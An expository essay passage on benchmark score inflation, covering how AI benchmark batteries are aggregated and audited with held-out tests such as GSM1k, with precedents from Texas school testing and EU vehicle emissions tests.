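Some of the nine tests also share features, so one kind of training could raise a model's scores on several of them. Language models judge the work in AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, which together carry 35% of the weight. If those judges overrate a certain style, a model trained to use that style could score higher on all three, even on tasks its developer had never seen. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for AA-Briefcase, which should reduce favouritism toward any one company's models but would not remove a bias that all the judges share.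 Another 25% of the weight comes from two tests in which a model types commands into a terminal. Training a model to use terminals would probably raise its scores on both, although it would also make the model more useful to many customers.

### More variety makes the ranking less stable

Choosing tests that have less in common makes it harder to target them all at once, but such tests also tend to disagree about which model is best. The overall ranking then depends on how the evaluator combines them. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) use voting theory to study this problem, treating tests as voters and models as candidates.

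Some batteries combine only the order of the models on each test. A common method is to rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that each one wins across all the tests. Suppose model A beats model B on six tests out of ten. Someone then adds a weak model, D, with these results:

| Number of tests | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, B, D |
| 3 | B, D, A |
| 1 | B, A, D |

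Before D was added, A had a win rate of 60% and B 40%. Afterwards, A wins 13 of its 20 comparisons (65%) and B wins 14 (70%), so B takes the lead even though neither model has changed. D wins only 15% of its comparisons. Zhang and Hardt give a similar example, in which a fourth model breaks a tie between two leaders.

The order of A and B now depends on whether someone happened to enter D, and B's developer would have a reason to enter it. This is a problem even if, as a defender of win rates could say, D exposed how badly A does on three of the tests.

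Other ways of combining the orders have faults of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining rankings can meet all of four reasonable demands. For a battery, Zhang and Hardt express them roughly as follows:

- No single test decides the whole ranking.
- If every test puts A above B, the battery does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tests order those two models.
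- The method works for every possible set of rankings, with at least three tests and three models.

Win rates do not meet the third demand. The fourth is the easiest to relax, because real tests give far more similar rankings than the theorem assumes. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for ways to avoid the impossibility result in benchmarks with several criteria.

This theorem doesn't apply to batteries that average the scores themselves, as Artificial Analysis does. The order of A and B doesn't depend on D in these batteries, but it does depend on how widely each test spreads the scores. For example, if A scores 90% and 60% on two tests of yes-or-no questions, and B scores 80% and 66%, A leads on average by 75% to 73%. If half of the first test's answer key is then replaced with random answers, A's expected score on it falls to 70% and B's to 65%. A still leads on that test, but B now has the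 higher expected average, by 65.5% to 65%, because halving the gap between their scores on the first test reduced its influence on the average.

Zhang and Hardt applied this kind of noise to seven real batteries and searched for the mixture that would change each ranking the most. They measured diversity on a scale from 0, where all the tests give the same ranking, to 1, where the rankings are random. The more diverse batteries tended to have less stable rankings. The search reversed the order of 11% of model pairs on GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tests with a diversity of 0.16. It reversed 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six less similar tests and had a diversity of 0.82.

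These figures describe the worst case, since the search could randomize almost all of a test's answer key. When it had to leave at least half of each key intact, it still reversed the order of 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one of the 100 models by about 45 places. Ordinary mistakes in an answer key would rarely combine so damagingly. But an evaluator's choice of weights, such as 25% for science, can have much the same effect as this noise, and no property of the models determines the right weight.

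Raschka, who tracks language models on his website, gives an example of a model with uneven scores. In version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science, for an overall score of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the overall score would be 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, it would be 23.4. Publishing the four scores lets customers apply their own weights. It also gives developers several rankings to compete in instead of one.

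### Scoring models by what the tasks demand

Both indices treat a benchmark as one unit, so what it measures has to be inferred from the scores. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the individual questions. It describes 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds or knowledge of a subject, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

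The researchers then plotted how the success of 15 models changed with the level of each demand, which gave every model an ability level on each scale. In one illustration, a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demand levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model reaches only level 2. Predictions based on the demands were better than the alternatives they tried, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

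This method would help an evaluator choose tests whose demands differ, instead of relying on the tests' names. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks also required abilities they were not meant to test, or lacked questions at some levels of the ability they were meant to test. A model's ability levels also don't depend on which other models took the test, whereas its rating in the Epoch Capabilities Index can change when other models' scores change.

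One of the 18 scales, atypicality, records how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized the answer to a common one. Another, volume, identifies questions that are hard only because they involve many easy steps. A separate measure records how easily someone could guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

The scales don't prevent targeting. If a developer trains a model on thousands of logic questions rated at level 4, the model may learn to answer that style of question and reach level 4 on the reasoning scale without reasoning any better elsewhere. The atypicality rating would be a warning only if that style were common in general, because the rating describes the question and doesn't depend on what a particular model was trained on.

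## Detecting gains that are specific to one benchmark

When a model's score on a benchmark rises after its developer has trained for it, an evaluator can test the same capability with a second test that the developer didn't train for. The benchmark is the targeted measure, and the second test is the audit measure. If the score rises by 20 points on the targeted measure and by 12 on the audit measure, 8 points of the gain seem to be specific to the benchmark.

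Let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the scores on the targeted measure before and after the training, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the scores on the audit measure. The estimated benchmark-specific gain is a difference of differences:

$$\hat{I} = (T_1 - T_0) - (A_1 - A_0).$$

If the audit is always five points harder, this lowers $A_0$ and $A_1$ equally and cancels out. Evaluators often have no scores from before the targeting began. They can then compare the suspect model $m$ with a control model $c$ that nobody trained toward the benchmark, perhaps because the model is older than the benchmark:

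$$\hat{I} = (T_m - A_m) - (T_c - A_c).$$

Here the control model's gap estimates how much harder the audit is.

Both formulas can mislead. Suppose the model's capability really improves by $g$ points, all of which appear in the targeted score, while only a fraction $k$ of the improvement appears in the audit score. Suppose also that practice adds $p_T$ undeserved points to the targeted score and $p_A$ to the audit score. Then

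$$\hat{I} = (1-k)\,g + p_T - p_A.$$

The result equals the true inflation, $p_T$, if the audit fully reflects real improvement ($k = 1$) and practice doesn't raise the audit score ($p_A = 0$).

### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers used this method long before anyone applied it to language models. In the 1990s, pupils in Texas had to pass a state test to finish high school, and the state used the scores in judging teachers and schools. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that carries no rewards or penalties.

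Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 standard deviations for white pupils and by up to 0.49 for black and Hispanic pupils. On NAEP, the gains were 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

For white pupils, $\hat{I}$ is therefore 0.18, more than half of the gain on the state test. White pupils nationwide also gained about 0.05 on NAEP, so at most 0.08 of the Texas gain on NAEP could be due to the state's own policies. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils improved much more on NAEP than pupils nationwide, but their gains on the state test were larger still. This comparison is rougher because the NAEP results cover 1992 to 1996 and the state results cover 1994 to 1998.

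Texas published the questions after each test and wrote new ones every year, but the new questions closely resembled the old ones in type, wording and content. Klein and colleagues did not know why results on the two tests differed, but they considered heavy practice on such questions a plausible explanation. If they were right, writing new questions every year did not prevent score inflation.

Klein and colleagues also tested about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, scores on the state mathematics test correlated at 0.46 with scores on another mathematics test. Among school averages, the correlation was only 0.02, although the averages on three tests without stakes correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88. With so few schools, the 0.02 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5, but hardly with one of 0.7 or more. Schools with many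 poor pupils did worse on the other tests but not on the state mathematics test. One explanation is that these schools practised more for the state test. If so, the extra practice would have distorted the ranking of schools as well as inflated their scores. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues don't claim that the pattern held across Texas.

Another team at RAND, the research institute where Klein and colleagues worked, had recently praised Texas for its NAEP results. The two reports answer different questions, although Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* treats them as contradictory. The earlier team compared states after adjusting for differences in their populations. A state can score well on NAEP, given its population, and still have inflated scores on its own test.

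Researchers found similar patterns elsewhere. In Kentucky, scores on the state test rose in every subject, most in reading and mathematics (White, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, 1997). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) examined how much of the improvement was real, and Klein and colleagues cite Kentucky as a case of score inflation. Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different tests.

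Chicago required pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or attend a six-week summer school, according to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002) found that scores on the Iowa test rose, but scores on a low-stakes state exam showed no comparable gains. Jacob attributes the rise largely to test-specific skills and greater pupil effort. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies, the kind of harm Campbell's second law predicts.

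The finding about effort exposes a weakness in the audit method. Klein and colleagues reasoned that pupils may not try hard on NAEP, but this lowers their scores by the same amount every year and so cancels out. If a new policy makes pupils try harder on the targeted test alone, however, the effect of effort doesn't cancel out, and the gap grows even if nobody has coached them.

Koretz and Beguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, proposed putting audit items inside the high-stakes test. If past papers always tested percentages with shop discounts, for example, a few new items could test percentages in another setting. Pupils would answer both kinds in the same sitting, so they would have the same reason to try on both. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) ran the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where earlier studies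 had already found inflation. According to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, the audit items worked as expected in many cases, despite severe biases that tended to hide inflation. Koretz complained in 2020, as quoted in Nonpartisan Education Review, that proposals to redesign tests in this way had not affected practice.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 targeted items and 85% on 1,000 audit items. The standard error of the difference is

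$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1000} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} = 0.0147,$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. The gap of five points is 3.4 standard errors, far more than the choice of items would normally produce by chance. But this calculation says nothing about the cause. The model may have memorized targeted items, or the audit items may be harder.

Now suppose a control model scores 70% on the targeted items and 66% on the audit items. Subtracting its four-point gap from the suspect model's five-point gap leaves one point of inflation, with a standard error of 2.6. But a given increase in difficulty usually lowers a score by fewer points when the score is close to 100%. The control model's odds of a right answer are 1.2 times as high on the targeted items as on the audit items. If that ratio also held for the suspect model, we would expect it to score 88.2% on the audit. It actually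 scored 85%, so the estimated inflation would be 3.2 points, or about 1.7 standard errors.

The estimate depends on how we convert difficulty for a weak model into difficulty for a strong one, and neither version of it is statistically clear. A control model that also scored about 90% on the targeted items would avoid this problem. Detecting small amounts of inflation also requires long tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap near 90%, an evaluator needs about 3,800 items in each test, even if the two tests are known to be equally hard.

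### A second set of school mathematics problems

The best-known audit of an AI benchmark examined GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a private counterpart with 1,205 new problems. According to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), the writers produced 2,108 problems without help from language models. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded those with conflicting answers. The team also removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K as closely as possible.

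The team checked in several ways that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people working under a time limit solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, a result that does not rule out a modest difference in either direction. The team also tested two language models that it considered free of contamination, but one of them, GPT-2, is almost useless for this purpose. Its largest version solved only 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones, so it would have failed nearly all the new problems whether or not they were harder.

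| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 77.6% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |

The drop of eight points was the largest among 63 models. At the 5% level, 17 models did significantly worse on the new problems and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences in total. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral did worse, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing.

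Models with similar GSM8K scores make better controls than GPT-2. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 6.2 points and Claude 3 Haiku lost 0.9, so the difference, $\hat{I}$, is 5.3 points, or 2.2 standard errors. If Haiku's score was also inflated, Llama's true inflation is higher than this. But Llama had one of the larger drops among the 63 models, so some of the difference is probably due to chance.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of inflation. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them before. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a developer kept test items out of the training data, but good evidence that the score reflects skill at such problems. Even the models with large drops had some of that skill.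 Phi-2, for example, lost about six points but still solved half of the new problems.

Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign that they had seen it in training, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops, 7.2 points, came from a mathematics model that did not assign the text especially high probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the problems, yet their scores barely dropped.

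GSM1k also couldn't detect most of the effect of training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a 19-point lead on GSM8K that disappeared when every model was trained on similar problems. That training would raise scores on GSM1k too, so $p_A$ would be nearly as large as $p_T$ and $\hat{I}$ would be close to zero.

### New numbers in old problems

Auditing a benchmark with computer-generated variants of its problems takes less work than writing new problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on 100 GSM8K problems and on 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Gemma 2 9B scored 87% on the originals and an average of 79% on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation and argued more broadly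 that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on the 100 original problems as exact. But a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3.4 points. They concede that the drops are not significant under a test that allows for error in both scores, though they defend their choice of test.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. Their method accounted for the basic difficulty that a problem shares with its variants. Only eight models showed a significant change, and for five of them the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

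They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. The larger numbers accounted for half of the significant results that remained. The variants therefore required somewhat harder arithmetic, and part of what looked like memorization was due to this difference in difficulty. With only 100 basic problems, a score could still be inflated by a few points without the result being significant.

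### Rebuilding a benchmark years later

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, proposed stricter rules for building an audit set after a benchmark is already public. They call the result a retro-holdout and require it to pass four checks:

- Models from before the benchmark's release find both sets about equally hard.
- A program trained to tell the two sets apart does no better than chance.
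- People can't tell them apart either.
- A numerical measure of meaning finds the new questions as similar to one another as the old ones are.

"Benchmark Inflation" rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and compared 20 models on the original and new questions. Some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the original, public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

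These gaps are larger than most on GSM1k, but the difficulty check behind them is weak. The three older models scored within a few points of each other on the two sets, but the margins of error were 2.8, 7.4 and 8.0 points, so the sets could still differ in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues recognize that the older models are bound to be weaker than the ones under suspicion. They also had to leave out the TruthfulQA questions that had been selected because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. Rebuilding those questions fairly would have required the same version, which is no longer available.

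### Audits of current models

All these results describe models from 2024 or earlier. They show that some developers' scores were inflated, but they don't show how inflated scores are today. Nobody seems to have built a new counterpart to a major benchmark and published results on it for the leading models of 2026. Cost may be one reason. GSM1k cost about $180,000, or $150 for each school-level problem, and research-level problems would cost far more.

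METR's comparison of SWE-bench scores with the judgments of software maintainers comes closest to an audit over time. It gives a positive $\hat{I}$, but the evidence is weak and covers no models from 2026.

Some new benchmarks come with an audit already built in. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions about Thai law, has a validation part, a test part and a reserve of 672 questions that will replace the test part if it leaks. For 13 models, scores on the validation and test parts differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. A new model that does much better on the validation part has probably trained on it. (The paper quotes a largest drop of 13% for GSM1k, but the revised GSM1k paper gives 8%.)

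This close match shows that the two parts are equally hard, which was hard to establish for GSM1k and the retro-holdout. It doesn't show that the models' developers avoid targeting benchmarks, because this one is new. A later gap will be easier to interpret because the evaluators compared the two parts before anyone could train on the questions.

### Designing a better audit

The best way to guard against a difference in difficulty between public and held-out items is to split them at random before release. If a benchmark is already fully public, the evaluator needs several control models about as strong as the suspect ones. To test the audit, an evaluator could also train two copies of an open model, only one of them on the public test items. If that copy shows a clear gap on the audit and the other shows none, the audit works at that level of capability.

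It is harder to tell whether an audit tests something different from the benchmark. Some of the gain in Texas that did not appear on NAEP may have been real learning about topics that Texas emphasized. If a model really improves by ten points and only eight of them appear on the audit, then $k$ is 0.8 and $\hat{I}$ is two points, even if nobody has targeted the benchmark.

To estimate $k$, an evaluator needs to know how scores on the two tests change when ability improves without targeting either test. Klein and colleagues couldn't measure this because only Texas used the state test. AI evaluators can run a series of older models, from weak to strong, on both tests and compare how fast the scores rise. The ImageNet replications made such a comparison, although researchers had developed those models using the old images. Evaluators should also say in advance what capability they are auditing.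 For example, putting larger numbers in GSM8K problems makes the comparison unfair if the benchmark is supposed to test reasoning, but not if it is supposed to test arithmetic.

The audit understates inflation when practice raises both scores. If practice adds seven undeserved points to the targeted score and five to the audit score, $\hat{I}$ is only two. Practice has less effect on an audit that differs more from the targeted test, as on-road tests do for cars, but such an audit is also more likely to test something else. It would help to use several audits that differ from the targeted test to varying degrees. For a mathematics benchmark, an evaluator might use new problems of the same kind, then the same mathematics in another format, then calculations from people's actual work. If a model keeps its gain on the new problems and loses it when the format changes, the developer has probably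 trained it on the format.

An audit also loses its value once developers can train for it. The retro-holdout for TruthfulQA is reliable only for models whose training data end before January 2024, when parts of the holdout appeared online. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Even a secret audit becomes less reliable if developers can use its results to improve their models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) measures this decline by checking how often a simulated attacker ranks first on a reused set of items but not on a held-out one. Evaluators can slow this decline by keeping some items in reserve, testing each model once after its release and publishing only whether the gap exceeds a limit.

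Even with these precautions, if customers start to choose models by their audit scores, developers will have as much reason to target the audit as they had to target the benchmark. NAEP avoids this problem by testing samples of pupils and reporting no results for individual pupils or schools, so a school has little to gain from preparing for the test. An AI audit could likewise publish the average score inflation for each benchmark without naming any model. Customers would then know how much to discount scores on that benchmark on average, but not which developers' scores are most inflated.

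## Vehicle emissions tests as a precedent

Carmakers in Europe must publish an official fuel figure from a laboratory test, and since about 2007 taxes and emission limits have depended on it. Anyone can check the figure against the fuel that drivers buy, so nobody had to design a separate audit measure. Researchers have made this comparison for new cars sold over more than twenty years, a far longer record than any AI benchmark has.

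### From a treadmill to an official figure

The EU tested cars with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) until a replacement began to take over in 2017. A driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars. One part of the schedule imitated city traffic and another faster roads. The test facility captured the exhaust and calculated from it how much fuel the car had burned. A separate test measured the car's air and rolling resistance by letting it coast to a stop.

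Nearly all the carbon in fuel turns into carbon dioxide (CO2), so a car's fuel consumption also determines its CO2 emissions. Each litre of petrol used per 100 kilometres adds about 22.8 grams of CO2 per kilometre, so a car that uses 5 litres per 100 kilometres emits about 114 grams per kilometre. Lower figures are better, so an error in the car's favour makes the official figure too low.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe how more money came to depend on a car's NEDC figure. For roughly a decade the figure appeared in advertisements and on energy labels, but no European law limited it. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 figure of all the cars a company sells. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and companies that left their cars unchanged would have paid an average fine of €1,250 per car. The limit became law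 in 2009, and enforcement began in 2012. France and Spain tied car taxes to the CO2 figure in 2008, Germany in 2009 and the Netherlands in 2010.

In the model of a developer with two kinds of effort, the reward $\lambda$ thus rose steeply within a few years while the test stayed the same. Economists rarely see such a clear example of what Lucas described.

### The gap under the old cycle

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has tracked the difference in a series of reports. It defines the gap as

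$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{road emissions} - \text{official emissions}}{\text{official emissions}}.$$

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combines data on 1.3 million cars from eight countries. They came from fuel cards, car magazines and websites such as Spritmonitor, where German drivers record how much fuel they buy. The table adds figures from ICCT's earlier editions, including the 2014 figure reported in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *ICCT*.

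| New cars of | Average of all sources | Spritmonitor alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% | 7% |
| 2010 | – | 21% |
| 2011 | – | 24% |
| 2014 | 38% | – |
| 2017 | 39% | 37% |

These figures shift by a few points between editions. ICCT announced a record gap of 42% in 2017, for example, but its next edition implies about 39% for the same cars. The rise is much larger than these revisions, and it appears in every source.

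Official emissions fell 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. When the average gap between official and road emissions is added to each figure, estimated road emissions fell 10%, from about 184 grams to 165.

ICCT found that the gap rose sharply when carmakers redesigned a model. Heavier traffic or more air conditioning could also widen the gap, but drivers have no reason to change their habits when a model is redesigned. The gap also grew faster in the EU than in the United States or Japan, according to ICCT (2017).

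### Taped seams, tuned engines and illegal software

Carmakers could lower a car's test figure without breaking any rule, because European law did not expressly forbid them to modify the test car. They removed side mirrors, roof racks and optional equipment, taped over the seams in the bodywork and overinflated the tyres. The test facilities depended on carmakers for their income, so they may have had little incentive to object. ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) stressed that its findings were not meant to incriminate manufacturers, since the NEDC was not designed to measure average fuel use and some of its features could be exploited.

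Carmakers could also design the car itself for the test cycle, by tuning the engine to be most efficient at the cycle's speeds and accelerations or by adding technology that does especially well in the test. For instance, a system that switches the engine off at a standstill saves more fuel in a test with many stops than on a motorway. Such engineering can save drivers some fuel, but less than they would expect from the official figure.

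Volkswagen broke the law by fitting diesel cars with software that recognized the emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of this in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. The ICCT had commissioned tests on American roads that found far more pollution than in the laboratory. The carsales article *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* credits the ICCT with helping to uncover the case.

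The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, so it explains little of the gap between fuel use in tests and on the road. That gap grew at every major carmaker, and all of them could use lawful methods to lower their test results. As with AI benchmarks, catching cheats would not have solved most of the problem.

### How much of the improvement was real

Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap between official and on-road fuel consumption with records from a Dutch fuel-card company. After they removed unreliable entries, the records covered 24 million fuel-station visits by 266,000 drivers. The gap was between 12% and 20% for cars released from 1998 to 2006, then rose to almost 55% for cars released in 2014. They conclude that about 65% of the improvement in official figures since the new policies was false.

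This is the audit formula from the previous section, with the official figure as the targeted measure and the fuel card as the audit. In the two-effort model, a false share of 65% means a unit of effort spent on shortcuts improved the official figure about 1.4 times as much as a unit spent on real engineering.

ICCT (2024) reached a similar result with reports from German drivers. Between 2009 and 2022, the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars, converted to the old test's scale, fell by 28 grams per kilometre, while their road emissions fell by 10. About 64% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

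The percentage gap rose partly because the official figures fell. If a car always used 0.9 litres more on the road than in the test, the gap would grow from 15% to 23% as the official figure fell from 6.2 litres to 4. The rise in the Dutch data was far larger. Reynaert and Sallee also found a clear rise when they measured the gap in litres, and it remained after they allowed for the car's model, fuel type and age, the season and the distance driven.

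Most of the Dutch drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel. They may have driven less economically than other people, which would affect the size of the gap but not its rise, unless their habits changed. The limits also applied to every carmaker, which left no comparison group, so Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence of gaming suggestive. They add that they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation.

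Official figures became too low, but the ranking of the cars did not clearly change. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap between official and on-road figures grew at all the carmakers they studied, while its spread across types of car hardly changed. Tietge and colleagues found that the spread among individual cars widened over time, but differences between drivers also contribute to that spread.

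### Who gained from the false improvement

Reynaert and Sallee also simulated a market in which carmakers had to cut their average official figure by 5%. Companies that complied honestly, by changing prices so that people bought more economical cars, raised the median price by €1,860. Companies that gamed the test avoided this increase, and buyers shared the savings. Deceived buyers chose cars somewhat worse for their needs, but they lost about a tenth as much from this as they gained from lower prices.

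Buyers thus gained overall even when they fully believed the official figures. The people the limit was meant to protect lost out. The difference between apparent and actual emission cuts was worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, assuming a ton of carbon does $40 of damage. Governments also lost tax revenue.

Tietge and colleagues list buyers among the losers, because an average driver paid about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figure implied. This is compatible with Reynaert and Sallee's result, which counts the extra cost of building a car that really matched the official figure. Their result depends on honest compliance being expensive, though. If the limit had forced carmakers to make improvements worth more to buyers than they cost, gaming would have hurt buyers as well.

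In the economic model, gaming hurts buyers when there is no emissions limit, because sellers charge more for a car that seems economical. AI benchmarks are closer to this case because no law requires an AI model to reach a minimum score. An inflated score therefore doesn't save the developer any compliance costs, and there are no savings to share with customers.

### A more realistic laboratory test

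The Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) applied to new types of car from September 2017 and to almost all new cars a year later. ICCT expected the procedure to halve the gap, but its European director, Peter Mock, warned of new loopholes, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017).

The latest results are in the report *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, June 2026). For cars registered in 2018, when both tests were in use, road emissions exceeded the old test's figures by 30% and the new test's by about 8%. The gap then grew again, reaching 12% in Spritmonitor data for cars registered in 2023, with no further rise in 2024.

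That is an increase of less than one percentage point a year, compared with almost two under the old cycle. However, fines and taxes did not all depend on the new test immediately. Until 2020 the EU still judged each company's average on the old test's scale, and countries switched their car taxes to the new figures at different times. At the end of 2023, the new test was still much more accurate than the old one. This is some evidence against the claim that any replacement test soon becomes as misleading as its predecessor, but fines had depended on WLTP figures for only three years.

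Some of the growth may instead have come from carmakers inflating their early figures. They had a reason to do so because the EU set later limits as percentage cuts from each company's starting point under the WLTP. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, warned that an extra 10 grams at the start would cancel more than half of the fuel savings expected by 2025. If companies did inflate their figures, the 8% gap was artificially small, and part of the later rise came from figures returning to normal.

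Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and the estimated road average by only 1%.

The 1% figure is probably too low because it compares drivers' reports for 2018 with readings from built-in fuel meters for 2023. For the same years, the meters show gaps five to seven points larger than the drivers' reports do. If both figures had come from one source, the real fall might have been about 5%, still less than a third of the official fall.

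### Tests on the road

The EU added a test outside the laboratory for air pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. A technician fits portable instruments to the exhaust and drives the car on public roads. The rules limit the route, speed and weather but don't set an exact driving sequence, so carmakers can't tune an engine to one schedule, and it is harder to write software that recognizes the test.

Traffic and weather also make two drives hard to compare. The EU therefore kept the laboratory test and added the road test as a pass-or-fail check. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A test with that much margin can catch a car like Volkswagen's, but it can't rank two cars that don't cheat.

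The ICCT wanted a similar test for CO2, with a maximum gap between laboratory and road results. It pointed to the United States, where independent tests of cars already in use had been routine for years and the gap had grown less. Reynaert and Sallee note that American law is also more explicit about the test car, so it is hard to say whether the independent tests or the more explicit law limited the gap's growth. EU law now requires national authorities to check official CO2 values on used cars, according to the European Commission.

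### A fuel meter in every car

Since 2021, the EU has required every new combustion or hybrid car to carry a meter that records its lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read the meter during repairs, and some cars send the data to their manufacturer wirelessly. The European Commission receives the records once a year.

The Commission published its first results in March 2024. Petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted 23.7% more than their official figures and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier* reports that the sample of 617,194 cars covered only 7.2% of that year's registrations. Díaz and colleagues later found gaps of 17.8% for petrol and 17.5% for diesel in data on 3.9 million cars from the same year. The first sample had apparently overstated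 the petrol gap by about six percentage points because it was not random.

For all non-plug-in cars with engines, the gap was 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. The carmakers' association ACEA had called the data in ICCT's earlier studies "not fully representative", according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The objection was fair, but the meters now show a larger gap than the drivers' reports on Spritmonitor, which mostly cover private cars. Company cars tend to have larger gaps.

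The gap recorded by the meters also varied by make. From 2021 to 2023 it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. At those averages, a Toyota with an official figure of 120 grams would emit about 131 grams on the road, and a Renault with the same figure would emit about 151. A buyer comparing official figures would not see this difference, though differences between drivers may explain some of it.

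Carmakers supplied all the meter data published so far, though they must demonstrate that the meters are accurate. Member states have collected data since 2023, but none of it was public when Díaz and colleagues wrote. Battery-electric cars don't have to carry meters yet, and TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, finds a growing gap between official and real-world energy use for these cars too.

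### Why plug-in hybrids emit five times the official figure

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on its engine. Its official figure depends on the utility factor, the share of the distance that the rules assume people drive electrically. If we ignore any use of the engine in electric mode, the official figure is

$$E = (1 - U)\,c,$$

where $U$ is the utility factor and $c$ is what the car emits when it runs on its engine. With $c = 150$ grams and $U = 0.85$, the official figure is 22.5 grams. If people actually drive only a quarter of the distance electrically, the car emits 112.5 grams, five times as much.

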